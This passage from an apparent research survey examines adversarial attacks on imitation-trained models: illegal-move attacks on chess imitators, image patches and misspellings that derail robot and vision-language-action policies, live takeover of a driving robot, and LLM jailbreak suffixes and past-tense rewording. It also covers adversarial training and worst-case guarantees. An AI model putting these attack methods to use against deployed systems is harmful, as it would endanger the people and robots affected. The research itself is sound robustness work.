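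Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ran a test of this kind in chess. One of their models learned to predict the next token in 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. All the moves in these games are legal. An illegal move can be within the range of outputs, since it may look like a legal move from another game, but it is outside the range of responses because no recorded player made it in that position.

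The adversary plays White, and at each turn it tries every legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. This requires the model's output probabilities but not its parameters. For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity also let the model play White against itself, replacing any illegal move by White with a legal one. The table shows the percentage of games in which the model made an illegal move as Black.

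| Opening | Model against itself | Model against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| From the training games | 28.7 | about 39 |
| 20 random legal moves | 20.3 | 66.7 |
| 40 random legal moves | 24.4 | 78.5 |
| 60 random legal moves | 35.1 | 86.4 |

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets predicted a legal move at least 99.75% of the time. That average is a poor guide to how they do against an opponent that looks for errors. The adversary gained most after random openings, which lead to positions that human players rarely reach. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had not learned the rules and looked reliable mainly because its games stayed close to familiar ones.

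The evidence that the adversary has an effect is weaker in games from ordinary openings. The figures above are for a model that always plays its most probable move. When it instead chose at random among its four most probable tokens at each step, it made an illegal move in 65% of games against the adversary and 62% of games against itself, so it leaves the range of human responses quite often even without an adversary. Small chances of error add up over a long game. Length may also matter because the training games had at most 150 moves, and many of the models in the study became unreliable beyond that.

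The model's activations nevertheless contain a fairly accurate record of the board. Balogh and Jelasity trained a simple classifier to read the position of the pieces from these activations. In a related attack on the Lichess model, about four in five of the model's illegal moves were also illegal in the position that the classifier read. The model therefore seems to make little use of this record when choosing a move.

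Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, provides a test of exploitation in the usual sense. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to imitate players with above-average ratings in 46,148 online human games, then added search. The resulting program was far less exploitable than earlier Diplomacy programs, one of which had only imitated people, and even an expert human could not exploit it in repeated games. Programs that only imitate people therefore seem easier to exploit. But people are exploitable too, so this doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from poor imitation.

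*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) contains a hint that the imitation itself can be poor. It describes exploiters built against a network that imitates human Diplomacy players. Some relied on an estimate of who was winning that had been learned from human games. The estimate was wrong for games played by the imitator, and these exploiters were weak. Although the network copied people's individual moves fairly well, its games as a whole apparently did not turn out as games between people do.

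There is little direct evidence on imitators built to match players of a given strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of chess networks that each predict the next move of human players in one range of ratings, without search. Maia and KataGo's human-style network, which predicts people's moves in Go, would both be good targets. An experimenter could train an adversary against Maia, then show the positions where Maia blundered to people in the same rating range. If those people avoided the blunders, the adversary would have taken Maia outside the range of human responses.

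In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained models to imitate people playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, then used reinforcement learning to train agents to cooperate with those models. The imitation models sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, when real players would presumably step aside. Carroll and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule that made stuck models take a random action.

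The agents also became fitted to the clone they trained with. When paired with a second clone, made from other recordings of the same game, they earned less than agents trained with that second clone. Their advantage over agents trained without human data was smaller with real people. Carroll and colleagues rewarded their agents only for serving soup, but an agent rewarded for making its partner fail could use the same training to look for situations in which a clone gets stuck.

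## How do altered inputs derail robots and cars trained on demonstrations?

Robot policies cloned from demonstrations are trained only to imitate, so they have no refusal training for an attacker to undo. If an altered image makes such a policy act unlike its demonstrator, the imitation itself has failed. These attacks therefore give clearer evidence than attacks on chatbots or Go programs about whether imitation keeps a model within the human range of behaviour.

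### Altering what the robot sees

Most of these attacks change the camera image. Let $s$ be the image, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be a pattern that the attacker adds to it. The pattern is an observation perturbation with size limit $\varepsilon$ if $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, meaning no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With a limit of 1/16, a mid-grey pixel at 0.50 can end up anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.56. The attacker may compute a new pattern for every frame or use a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern for all frames. A universal perturbation gives the attacker less freedom, but it is computed before the robot starts.

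A physical patch is a printed picture that the attacker places in the camera's view. It can have any colours but covers only a small part of the image. Because the patch may appear at various angles and distances, attackers usually optimize it under random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the robot to go wrong, and looks for the pattern that solves

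$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,L(\pi(s+\delta),\,a)\,\big].$$

Here $D$ is a set of demonstrations, $a$ is what the demonstrator did on seeing $s$, and $L$ is the loss that the policy's developers used in training. The developers chose the policy's parameters to make this loss small, and the attacker chooses the pattern to make it large. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an action $a^*$, such as moving left, and solves

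$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\,L(\pi(s+\delta),\,a^*)\,\big].$$

### One fixed pattern against five cloning methods

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) describes attacks on diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of movements. The attacks worked even though the many steps and the randomness seemed likely to make such policies hard to attack. On a simulated task of moving a can, one policy succeeded 92% of the time with clean images and 88% with random noise added. A single fixed adversarial pattern cut the success rate to 10%, and a new pattern for each frame cut it to 2%.

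The cube-lifting policy was harder to disrupt. It still succeeded 62% of the time under an untargeted attack that used a new pattern for each frame, but only 2% of the time under a targeted attack. Errors from the untargeted attack may vary in direction and partly cancel out, unlike the targeted attack's steady push in one direction.

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, compared five cloning methods under universal perturbations:

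- Vanilla behaviour cloning outputs a single action and learns by reducing the squared error.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and can represent several different good actions at once.
- Implicit behaviour cloning scores many candidate actions and picks the best one.
- Diffusion policy is the method that Chen and colleagues attacked.
- VQ-BeT uses a transformer to predict codes that stand for short pieces of movement.

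The simulated robot had to lift a cube, move a soda can from one bin to another, or fit a square nut onto a rod. Its policies had learned from skilled human demonstrators. Kalra and colleagues altered the images from both cameras, limiting the size of the changes to 1/16, but did not alter the robot's readings of its own position. The table shows success rates in per cent over 150 attempts, before and after a white-box attack.

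| Method | Cube, before | Cube, after | Can, before | Can, after | Nut, before | Nut, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 97 | 7 | 76 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | 95 | 0 | 90 | 5 | 51 | 0 |
| Implicit | 76 | 69 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diffusion policy | 100 | 47 | 97 | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| VQ-BeT | 100 | 41 | 97 | 1 | 59 | 2 |

Averaged over the five methods, success fell by 65% on the cube and by about 98% on each of the other two tasks. Lifting a cube requires less precision than fitting a nut onto a rod, so a small disturbance is less likely to cause failure. The figures of 47 and 41 are rough because results varied widely between repetitions.

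The attack barely reduced implicit cloning's performance on the cube task, and the method could hardly do the other tasks even without an attack. Kalra and colleagues think that comparing many candidate actions protects it against a fixed pattern. The attack may also be poorly suited to this method, because a pattern can raise the training loss without changing which candidate scores best.

They then tested patterns made for one policy on others whose parameters the attacker had not seen. On the can task, a pattern made for a diffusion policy cut vanilla cloning's success rate to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise of the same size, and cut VQ-BeT's to 50%, compared with 93%. The effect was often small in the other direction. For example, the diffusion policy still fitted the nut 93% of the time under a pattern made for vanilla cloning, compared with 96% under random noise. All the policies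 used the same kind of network to process images, which may help patterns transfer.

On the cube task, patterns hardly transferred between policies. The largest reduction the paper reports there, 88%, was for LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 41% with random noise alone. A diffusion policy still lifted the cube 97% of the time when attacked with a pattern made for a separately trained diffusion policy. An attacker without access to a policy's parameters can therefore do serious damage on precise tasks but may achieve little on an easy one.

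### Patches and misspelt instructions

Vision-language-action models take a written instruction and a camera image and output a robot's movements. Developers typically train them first on images and text, then on recorded demonstrations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked one such model, OpenVLA, with patches. In simulation, the robot failed 23.5% of its tasks without a patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and all of them with the most effective patch. On a real arm, the attack succeeded in over 43% of 100 trials.

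Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that a picture resembling an arm could mislead the models because their training data showed so few kinds of robot from so few camera angles.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made patches that look like ordinary pictures, using only the actions that the model output. With these patches, OpenVLA failed in 86% of simulated runs. The paper counts every failed run as a successful attack, so the fair comparison is with the failure rate for an ordinary picture in the same kind of position, which was 39.5%. A second model, $\pi_0$-FAST, failed in 100% of runs with the patches and 20.8% with an ordinary picture.

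They also printed a patch and showed it to a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away, and froze again when they put it back. In another test, a patch made the arm move forward by mistake. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem about robots did not establish whether any real scene could trigger a chosen action, but in these tests printed patches triggered two very simple actions.

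In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, another team (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) built a fixed patch from only the opening part of a robot's run. The patch still disrupted the rest of the task, in simulation and on a real robot. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes wrapping the pattern around a ball in the robot's workspace.

Attackers can also alter the instruction given to a robot. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for small edits that make a robot carry out a different task. In their main example, the robot is told to put a bowl on the stove, but misspelling "stove" as "staove" makes it put the bowl on a plate. The edited instruction was not allowed to mention the plate and still had to be readable as the original command.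 An attack counted only if the robot finished the attacker's task and failed the original one.

Such edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine models and changed an average of 3.4 characters. Puthumanaillam and colleagues included only episodes in which the robot could do either task when asked plainly. They also found edits that worked on a real robot arm. In one model, they traced the effect to the misspelt word. When they replaced the model's activations for that word with those for the correct spelling, the robot's first movements stopped resembling the plate task.

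Putting a bowl on a plate is well within the human range of behaviour, but doing it in response to "staove" is not, because a person who reads that word will almost certainly go to the stove. A spelling checker cut the attack's success on one model from 95% to 32%, and replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a list of known tasks cut it to 7%.

### How one wrong action leads to the next

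An attack can ruin a task without causing a large error at any single step. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulated attacks on OpenVLA, the patch changed the arm's position commands by only 11% of the largest possible error, averaged over recorded images, yet the robot failed 99.5% of its tasks. This is partly because a small push in the wrong direction at every step adds up. The errors also carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covers, as a misaligned grasp can do even without an attacker.

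Puthumanaillam and colleagues give an inequality that describes this growth. Let $d_k$ be the distance, after $k$ steps, between the robot's state and the state that a reference controller would have reached from the same start. The demonstrator can serve as the reference, provided that small changes in the situation lead to only small changes in what the demonstrator does. Let $m_k$ be the difference between the robot's action and what the demonstrator would do in the robot's current state. Then

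$$d_{k+1} \le \alpha\, d_k + c\, m_k.$$

The constant $c$ limits how much a difference in action can change the next state. The constant $\alpha$ limits how much an existing gap can grow in one step, even if the robot now acts exactly as the demonstrator would. Since both start in the same state, $d_0 = 0$, and applying the inequality $K$ times gives

$$d_K \le c \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha^{K-1-k}\, m_k.$$

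If $\alpha = 1.1$ and the task takes 50 steps, a mismatch at the first step counts about 107 times as much as an equal mismatch at the last. If $\alpha$ is below 1, an early mismatch counts less than an equal one later.

The inequality gives only an upper limit on the robot's drift for given mismatches $m_k$. Training keeps these mismatches small in situations that resemble the demonstrations. An attacker makes the first ones large by altering the image, and later ones can grow without further alterations because the robot is now in a situation unlike the demonstrations.

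The frozen arm in the bread task recovered when the patch was gone, perhaps because freezing had left it in a familiar position. A robot that has knocked over the basket may not recover as easily.

### Taking over a policy that drives

An end-to-end driving policy computes steering directly from camera images, and developers can train one to imitate human drivers. Kalra and colleagues cite Boloor and colleagues (2019) and Hall and colleagues (2020), who used white-box attacks to derail standard behaviour-cloned policies in driving simulators. Physical tests are scarcer. Sato and colleagues (2021) used patches on the road surface to attack lane centring, a narrower function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane.

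The closest physical test of a cloned driver used a small wheeled robot in a corridor. Its diffusion policy had learned from 30 remotely operated human drives, totalling under 13 minutes. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) took control of this policy while it was running. They also took control of three simulated policies, which pushed a block, flew a delivery drone and moved through a home.

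Four of the researchers acted as attackers. They pressed keys to switch between prepared patterns in the camera feed, each of which biased the policy towards one direction. They steered the policy to targets that only they could see, and succeeded in all 40 attempts on each of the four tasks. When an attacker released the key, the policy returned to its normal behaviour.

The individual patterns were not very precise. For the corridor robot, they shifted the planned movement in the intended direction in about 75 to 97% of images, depending on the version of the policy. In the block task, holding one pattern in place made the robot drift steadily off course, so compounding error is a problem for the attacker too. Operators solved it by watching the robot and repeatedly switching patterns to correct its course, which kept it close to the intended line.

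The operators also got the block-pushing policy to do things it could not do by itself. When Yin and colleagues moved the visible goal in that task, the policy failed in all 40 attempts because it kept heading for the original goal. Each movement under attack may resemble something in the demonstrations, but the whole route leads somewhere no demonstration went. The route is outside the range of behaviour of the people who recorded the demonstrations, but within the range of people who drive robots in general.

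The attacker needed the policy's parameters and the ability to alter its camera feed digitally. An attacker with that much access might also be able to send commands directly to the motors. Yin and colleagues leave a version with printed patches for future work.

### What a person would do with the same image

None of these experiments tested whether a demonstrator would go wrong when shown the altered images. With a size limit of 1/16, the cube and the gripper remain easy to see, so a person steering by the same camera feed would presumably still lift the cube. The takeover experiment offers some incidental evidence, since operators in the simulated tasks saw the camera view with the pattern on it and could still tell where they were going. However, they knew the pattern was an attack and were not trying to do the robot's original task.

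In a proper test, the original demonstrators would repeat the task through clean and altered feeds, at the low resolution the policy receives. The test would matter most for large patches and strong patterns, since altered images can mislead people too.

People also drop cans and miss rods, so a robot that fails at a task hasn't necessarily behaved inhumanly. Kalra et al. and Chen et al. measured only how well the robot did its task, so their results don't show whether it moved in a way that no person would. The results can still be evidence that the robot exceeds the human bound if it fails much more often than people would. If a person using the altered feed would fail one time in fifty and the robot fails every time, the robot's failure rate is 50 times the person's, which puts it outside the human range for any $k$ below 50.

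Han and colleagues also measured the share of steps in which the robot took the attacker's chosen action. This distinguishes an attacker controlling the robot from the robot simply performing badly, but the chosen action can be one that people also take. For example, demonstrators sometimes pause, though they would not stop halfway through a task whenever a certain picture came into view.

The patch experiments on OpenVLA come closest to measuring inhuman movement. Wang and colleagues calculated how far each command was from the demonstrator's recorded one, as a share of the largest possible error, and their strongest attack reached 33% on one axis of movement. They also describe erratic motion that could injure someone nearby, including runs in which the arm left the camera's view. But a command far from one demonstrator's choice may still be one that another demonstrator would have made,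 because there are often several good ways to reach for a can. To find out whether the attacked robot's movements fall outside the human range, researchers would need to compare them with a large collection of human attempts, including failed ones.

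## Why do such inputs exist, and does training against them remove them?

Adversarial inputs defeat chatbots, Go programs and robots, which have little in common except that they run on neural networks trained on a limited set of examples. Researchers have proposed several general explanations but have not agreed on one. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which give each picture one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. A classifier trained on labels supplied by people is a simple kind of imitator, since it is trained to give the label a person would.

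### Inputs that the training data does not cover

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are more than $10^{7000}$ possible images. Two networks can agree on all 50,000 training images and disagree on most of the rest, because the training loss depends only on their outputs for the training images. On unfamiliar images, a network's answer depends on its architecture and on which of the many well-fitting parameter settings the optimizer reached, and neither does much to make that answer the one a person would give.

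This explanation fits KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which its training games hardly ever contained, but it can't account for every case. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples among images that resemble the training data. Similarly, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that language models trained to resist attacks still comply when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to training sets that miss much of the ordinary text people might write.

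### Predictive patterns that people do not use

A model may also go wrong because of something it has learned correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from an image $x$, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label:

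$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, so a network will pick up useful features that are not robust, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can reverse these features with a tiny change to the input.

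To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, say of a dog, and picked a new class, say cat. They altered the picture slightly until a standard classifier labelled it "cat", then stored it with that label. To a person, the new training set would look like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

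| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, new class picked at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is more surprising because the labels were changed by a fixed rule. Such a rule might label every dog picture "cat", so a network that learned from the visible animal would label real dogs as cats. The network still labelled many real pictures correctly, so it must have learned to do so from the faint alterations.

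There are two objections. Goh showed that a little of the visible content can leak into the randomly relabelled set and help the new network, though this can't easily explain the last row, where the visible content points to the wrong class. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful features, so useful features aren't the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues accept this.

People may be able to see some of what the networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images.

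The result matters for any imitator, because training a model to match people's answers doesn't require it to reach them in the same way. A robot policy could predict a demonstrator's movements from a faint pattern in the camera image that the demonstrator never noticed. It would then match the demonstrator only until someone changed the pattern.

The same features may explain why attacks transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures. The kinds that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for a different network.

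### Many small changes that add up

Another explanation depends on the number of inputs. Take a model that multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 1 and changes of 0.01 that all push the output in the same direction, the output moves by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. This is why random noise is a poor test of robustness, as the experiments on robots also showed.

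Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that adversarial examples exist because neural networks are close to linear. Salvatore and colleagues object that, if so, a single large step would work about as well as many small ones, but attacks that recalculate the direction at each step work better. The linearity argument also fits images better than text, since an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount.

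Salvatore and colleagues offer their own explanation, based on the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident. To measure how many directions the samples spread out in, they used the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

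where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. It equals 1 if the samples vary along one direction only, and 3,072 if they vary equally along all the directions that a CIFAR-10 picture allows. Real photographs of one class scored about 10, and a standard network's samples about 3,060. In a simplified model, increasing the dimension of such a set from low to full brings it much closer to a random image, cutting the squared distance from about 500 to about 50. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every picture, so a small change is enough to reach it.

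Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, but even the most robust network's sets had a dimension of about 250. The correlation is less informative than it looks, because high dimension may be another way of describing the weakness rather than its cause. If a slight change turns any noise into a "cat", the samples keep nearly all the variety of the noise they started from, and that alone makes their dimension high.

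*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. These explanations are not mutually exclusive.

### Images that only the network recognizes

An adversarial example usually looks unchanged to a person but changes the network's response. Model metamers instead look different to people but produce nearly the same response in the network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made them by recording a network's activations at one stage while it processed a photograph, then adjusting the pixels of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. Later stages receive only this stage's output, so the network also gives the noise the same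 label as the photograph.

Volunteers sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognized those matched at early stages, but for the latest stages of standard networks their accuracy fell almost to chance (about 6%). Many of these images looked like noise. Recognition also dropped sharply for speech networks, where listeners had to pick the word they heard from 793 options. Volunteers also struggled to recognize late-stage metamers from networks that had learned from images without labels.

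On photographs, people and networks largely agree, and a standard accuracy score measures only that agreement. Metamers show that the two label other inputs differently. A difference in skill would not explain this, because a person who sees noise where the network answers "horse" hasn't made a mistake; the image contains no visible horse. If people choose "horse" one time in sixteen and the network always does, the network's probability is 16 times theirs. The ratio would presumably be much higher if people could answer "noise". The network is outside the range of human responses even if its accuracy on photographs equals theirs.

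Other networks also mostly failed to recognize metamers generated from the late stages of a standard vision network. Networks share faint predictive patterns, but much of what metamers reveal seems specific to one network. People might have their own metamers, which nobody can construct without access to the brain's responses. Feather and colleagues doubt such quirks are unavoidable, because some changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier to recognize.

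### Training image classifiers on attacks

One of those changes is adversarial training, the standard defence. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the original answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training minimises the average loss over pictures from the training distribution, where the loss for each picture is the worst case over small changes to it. A common version takes ten attack steps for each training step, so it needs about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

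Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how far adversarial training can go on CIFAR-10 when no pixel may change by more than 8/255. Their best network classified 93.68% of clean pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack, up from the previous record of 71.07%. They predicted from hundreds of training runs that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% regardless of computing power. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

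Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people would also correctly label every picture that the network got right, human accuracy on the whole test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid, either because no object was clearly visible or because the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something other than the labelled object. Excluding these raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%. This 17-point gap is a better measure of how far the network is from people than the 26 points between its original score and 100%. But the human estimate comes from only three colleagues, and nobody had optimized the pictures to fool people.

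Adversarial training also relies on the assumption that a person would give the same answer to a picture after any permitted change. Invalid pictures show that this assumption can fail. When it does, training teaches the network to give an answer that people no longer would.

In Feather and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize, but metamers generated from late network stages remained harder to recognize than natural images. Across 25 adversarially trained vision networks, those that resisted attacks best did not have significantly more recognizable metamers than the others. A good robustness score is therefore weak evidence that a network responds to unusual inputs as people do.

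### Training language models on attacks

Searching for a new adversarial suffix for every training example takes a lot of compute, so many developers instead alter the vectors inside the model, which they can adjust smoothly, and train it to behave well despite the change. This doesn't always protect against attacks that use real tokens. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tested it on inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, to which an attacker could add a ten-token suffix. Attacks succeeded 88% of the time after full training on altered vectors and 52% after training with the paper's method, which uses less compute. The best defence on this task was an older method that trains on optimized suffixes.

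*MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of attack by changing both the text and the vectors of the same training example, which generally worked better than training on the two changes separately. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives extra weight to the attacks that a model handles worst. This lowered attack success in most settings across four models, but sometimes made a model refuse too much. Its experiments took at least 1,162 GPU-hours, and those on the method that needs less compute took about 800. Both are small amounts by the standards of training language models.

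*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how much compute attackers and defenders need to keep attack success at 2%. For a model of a given size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training increased the compute the attacker needed, but did not double it. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. However, no model adversarially trained to detect spam reliably resisted attacks when the attacker moved the adversarial string to the start of the message.

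How much a model's size helps depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Reaching a 50% risk of harmful output took 19.8 times as much computing on the larger model with greedy coordinate gradient, but only 2.7 times as much with another attack, JailBroken. Even on the larger model, the gradient attack took only 482 trillion operations, which one of the processors in Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate could perform in about a second. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven language models and found that size did not predict robustness. Attacks that disguise a request had some success on every model.

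These experiments mostly measure whether a model gives a harmful or wrong answer, not whether it responds as a person would. The developer can reuse the original label for a picture with a few altered pixels, but usually trains the model to refuse a request followed by gibberish. Even if this training worked perfectly and the model always refused such requests, it would not reproduce how people respond to gibberish, because no training example records that.

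### FAR.AI's forecast of 2023

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI estimated a 20% probability that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. Transformative AI here means systems on which a large part of the world economy would depend.

"Solved" here means only that nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Attackers might still trick the system into bad trades or divert its resources for a time. FAR.AI thought an early solution could come from an unexpected insight or from steady progress alongside general capabilities. It considered a later solution more likely because by then far more money would depend on robust systems, and AI could do some of the research. It compared this to cryptography, where codebreakers kept up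 with new ciphers for decades until the standard adopted in 2001, which is still secure. It said the problem might also never be solved, because better machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders.

FAR.AI also wrote that nobody had yet measured how robustness grows with scale. Researchers have since measured it. Their measurements imply that, on images, current methods would need far more than any realistic budget to reach human-level robustness. In language models, size and training improve robustness, but the gains often fail to carry over to a different attack. The Go defences tested since then have also lost to new adversaries.

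None of this solves the problem, and three and a half years of the time available for solving it before transformative AI have passed. The 20% estimate for a solution by then now looks too high unless transformative AI is still a long way off. The evidence is less useful for judging whether a solution would come afterwards or never, because FAR.AI expected a later solution to come from incentives and automated research that would only appear once transformative AI existed. Attack success rates are also an imperfect guide to either outcome, since a model can fail often under attack without giving anyone the means to cause a catastrophe.

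## Do guarantees for imitators hold when an adversary picks the input?

Adversarial training protects a model against the attacks its developers thought to try, whereas a proof could cover inputs that nobody has tried. The usual proof about an imitator limits its average error on inputs like those in its training data. An adversary can easily pick inputs that this limit doesn't cover. The stronger guarantees that hold against an adversary all require something extra, such as a person the model can ask or the option for the model not to answer.

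### How far an average-case guarantee stretches

Let $p$ be the distribution of training inputs and, as before, $e(x)$ the imitator's error on input $x$. The guarantee is that

$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x) \le \varepsilon.$$

In use, the inputs come from some other distribution $q$. If no input is more than $c$ times as common in use as in training, so that $q(x) \le c\,p(x)$ for every $x$, then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; c\sum_x p(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; c\,\varepsilon.$$

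With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $c = 100$, the average error in use is at most one in ten thousand, so the guarantee still holds after a moderate change in what users ask.

Now suppose an adversary sends the same input $x^*$ every time, and that this input had a probability of $10^{-30}$ in training. Then $q(x^*) = 1$, so $c$ has to be at least $10^{30}$, and the bound is at least $10^{30} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{24}$. This bound is useless because the error can never exceed 1. A better proof would not help, because complete failure on $x^*$ adds only $10^{-30}$ to the average error, far less than the guarantee allows. Developers would have to push $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-30}$ to rule out that failure.

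The bound already guarantees nothing at $c = 10^6$. An imitator can meet the guarantee and still fail on every input in a set whose total probability is one in a million. An attacker who draws inputs only from that set will make it fail every time and doesn't need to find any particular string.

### A bound that would be enough

A stronger guarantee would keep the model within the range of human responses on every input $x$, so that for every output $y$,

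$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \le k\,P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x).$$

Let $h(x,y) \ge 0$ be the harm done by output $y$ after input $x$. Multiplying both sides by $h$ and adding up gives, for any distribution $q$ whatever,

$$\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)\,h(x,y) \;\le\; k\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)\,h(x,y).$$

Even if the adversary puts all of $q$ on one input, the expected harm is at most $k$ times what people would cause given the same input. Suppose a fraudulent email fools one clerk in 10,000 into sending away \$50,000, an expected loss of \$5 per email. A model with $k = 3$ loses at most \$15 per email on average. The attacker can raise that limit only by finding an email that fools more clerks.

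Limiting the error $e(x)$ on every input would protect less well against rare disasters than the multiplicative bound does. If the error never exceeds 0.001, the model may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something no person would ever do, and an attacker can try thousands of times. Under the multiplicative bound, the probability of such an act is zero.

If the bound holds only for each step an agent takes, the factors multiply over its whole course of action, so $k = 1.1$ allows a ratio of about 13,800 after 100 steps.

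Finite data cannot establish this bound for a flexible model. Two demonstrators could behave identically on every input except $x^*$, where one always refuses and the other always complies. Even in $10^{15}$ training examples, the chance that $x^*$ appears is about $10^{-15}$, so the data almost certainly look the same whichever demonstrator produced them. On $x^*$, the bound requires the model to comply with probability zero if the demonstrator refuses, and to refuse with probability zero if the demonstrator complies. A model that must do one or the other cannot satisfy both requirements, however large $k$ is.

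Developers can avoid this problem by making an assumption in advance, for instance that people treat $x^*$ like a similar input in the data, or that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known family. They can also have the model give both actions zero probability on $x^*$ and hand the decision to a person, which satisfies the bound for both demonstrators.

### Asking the demonstrator

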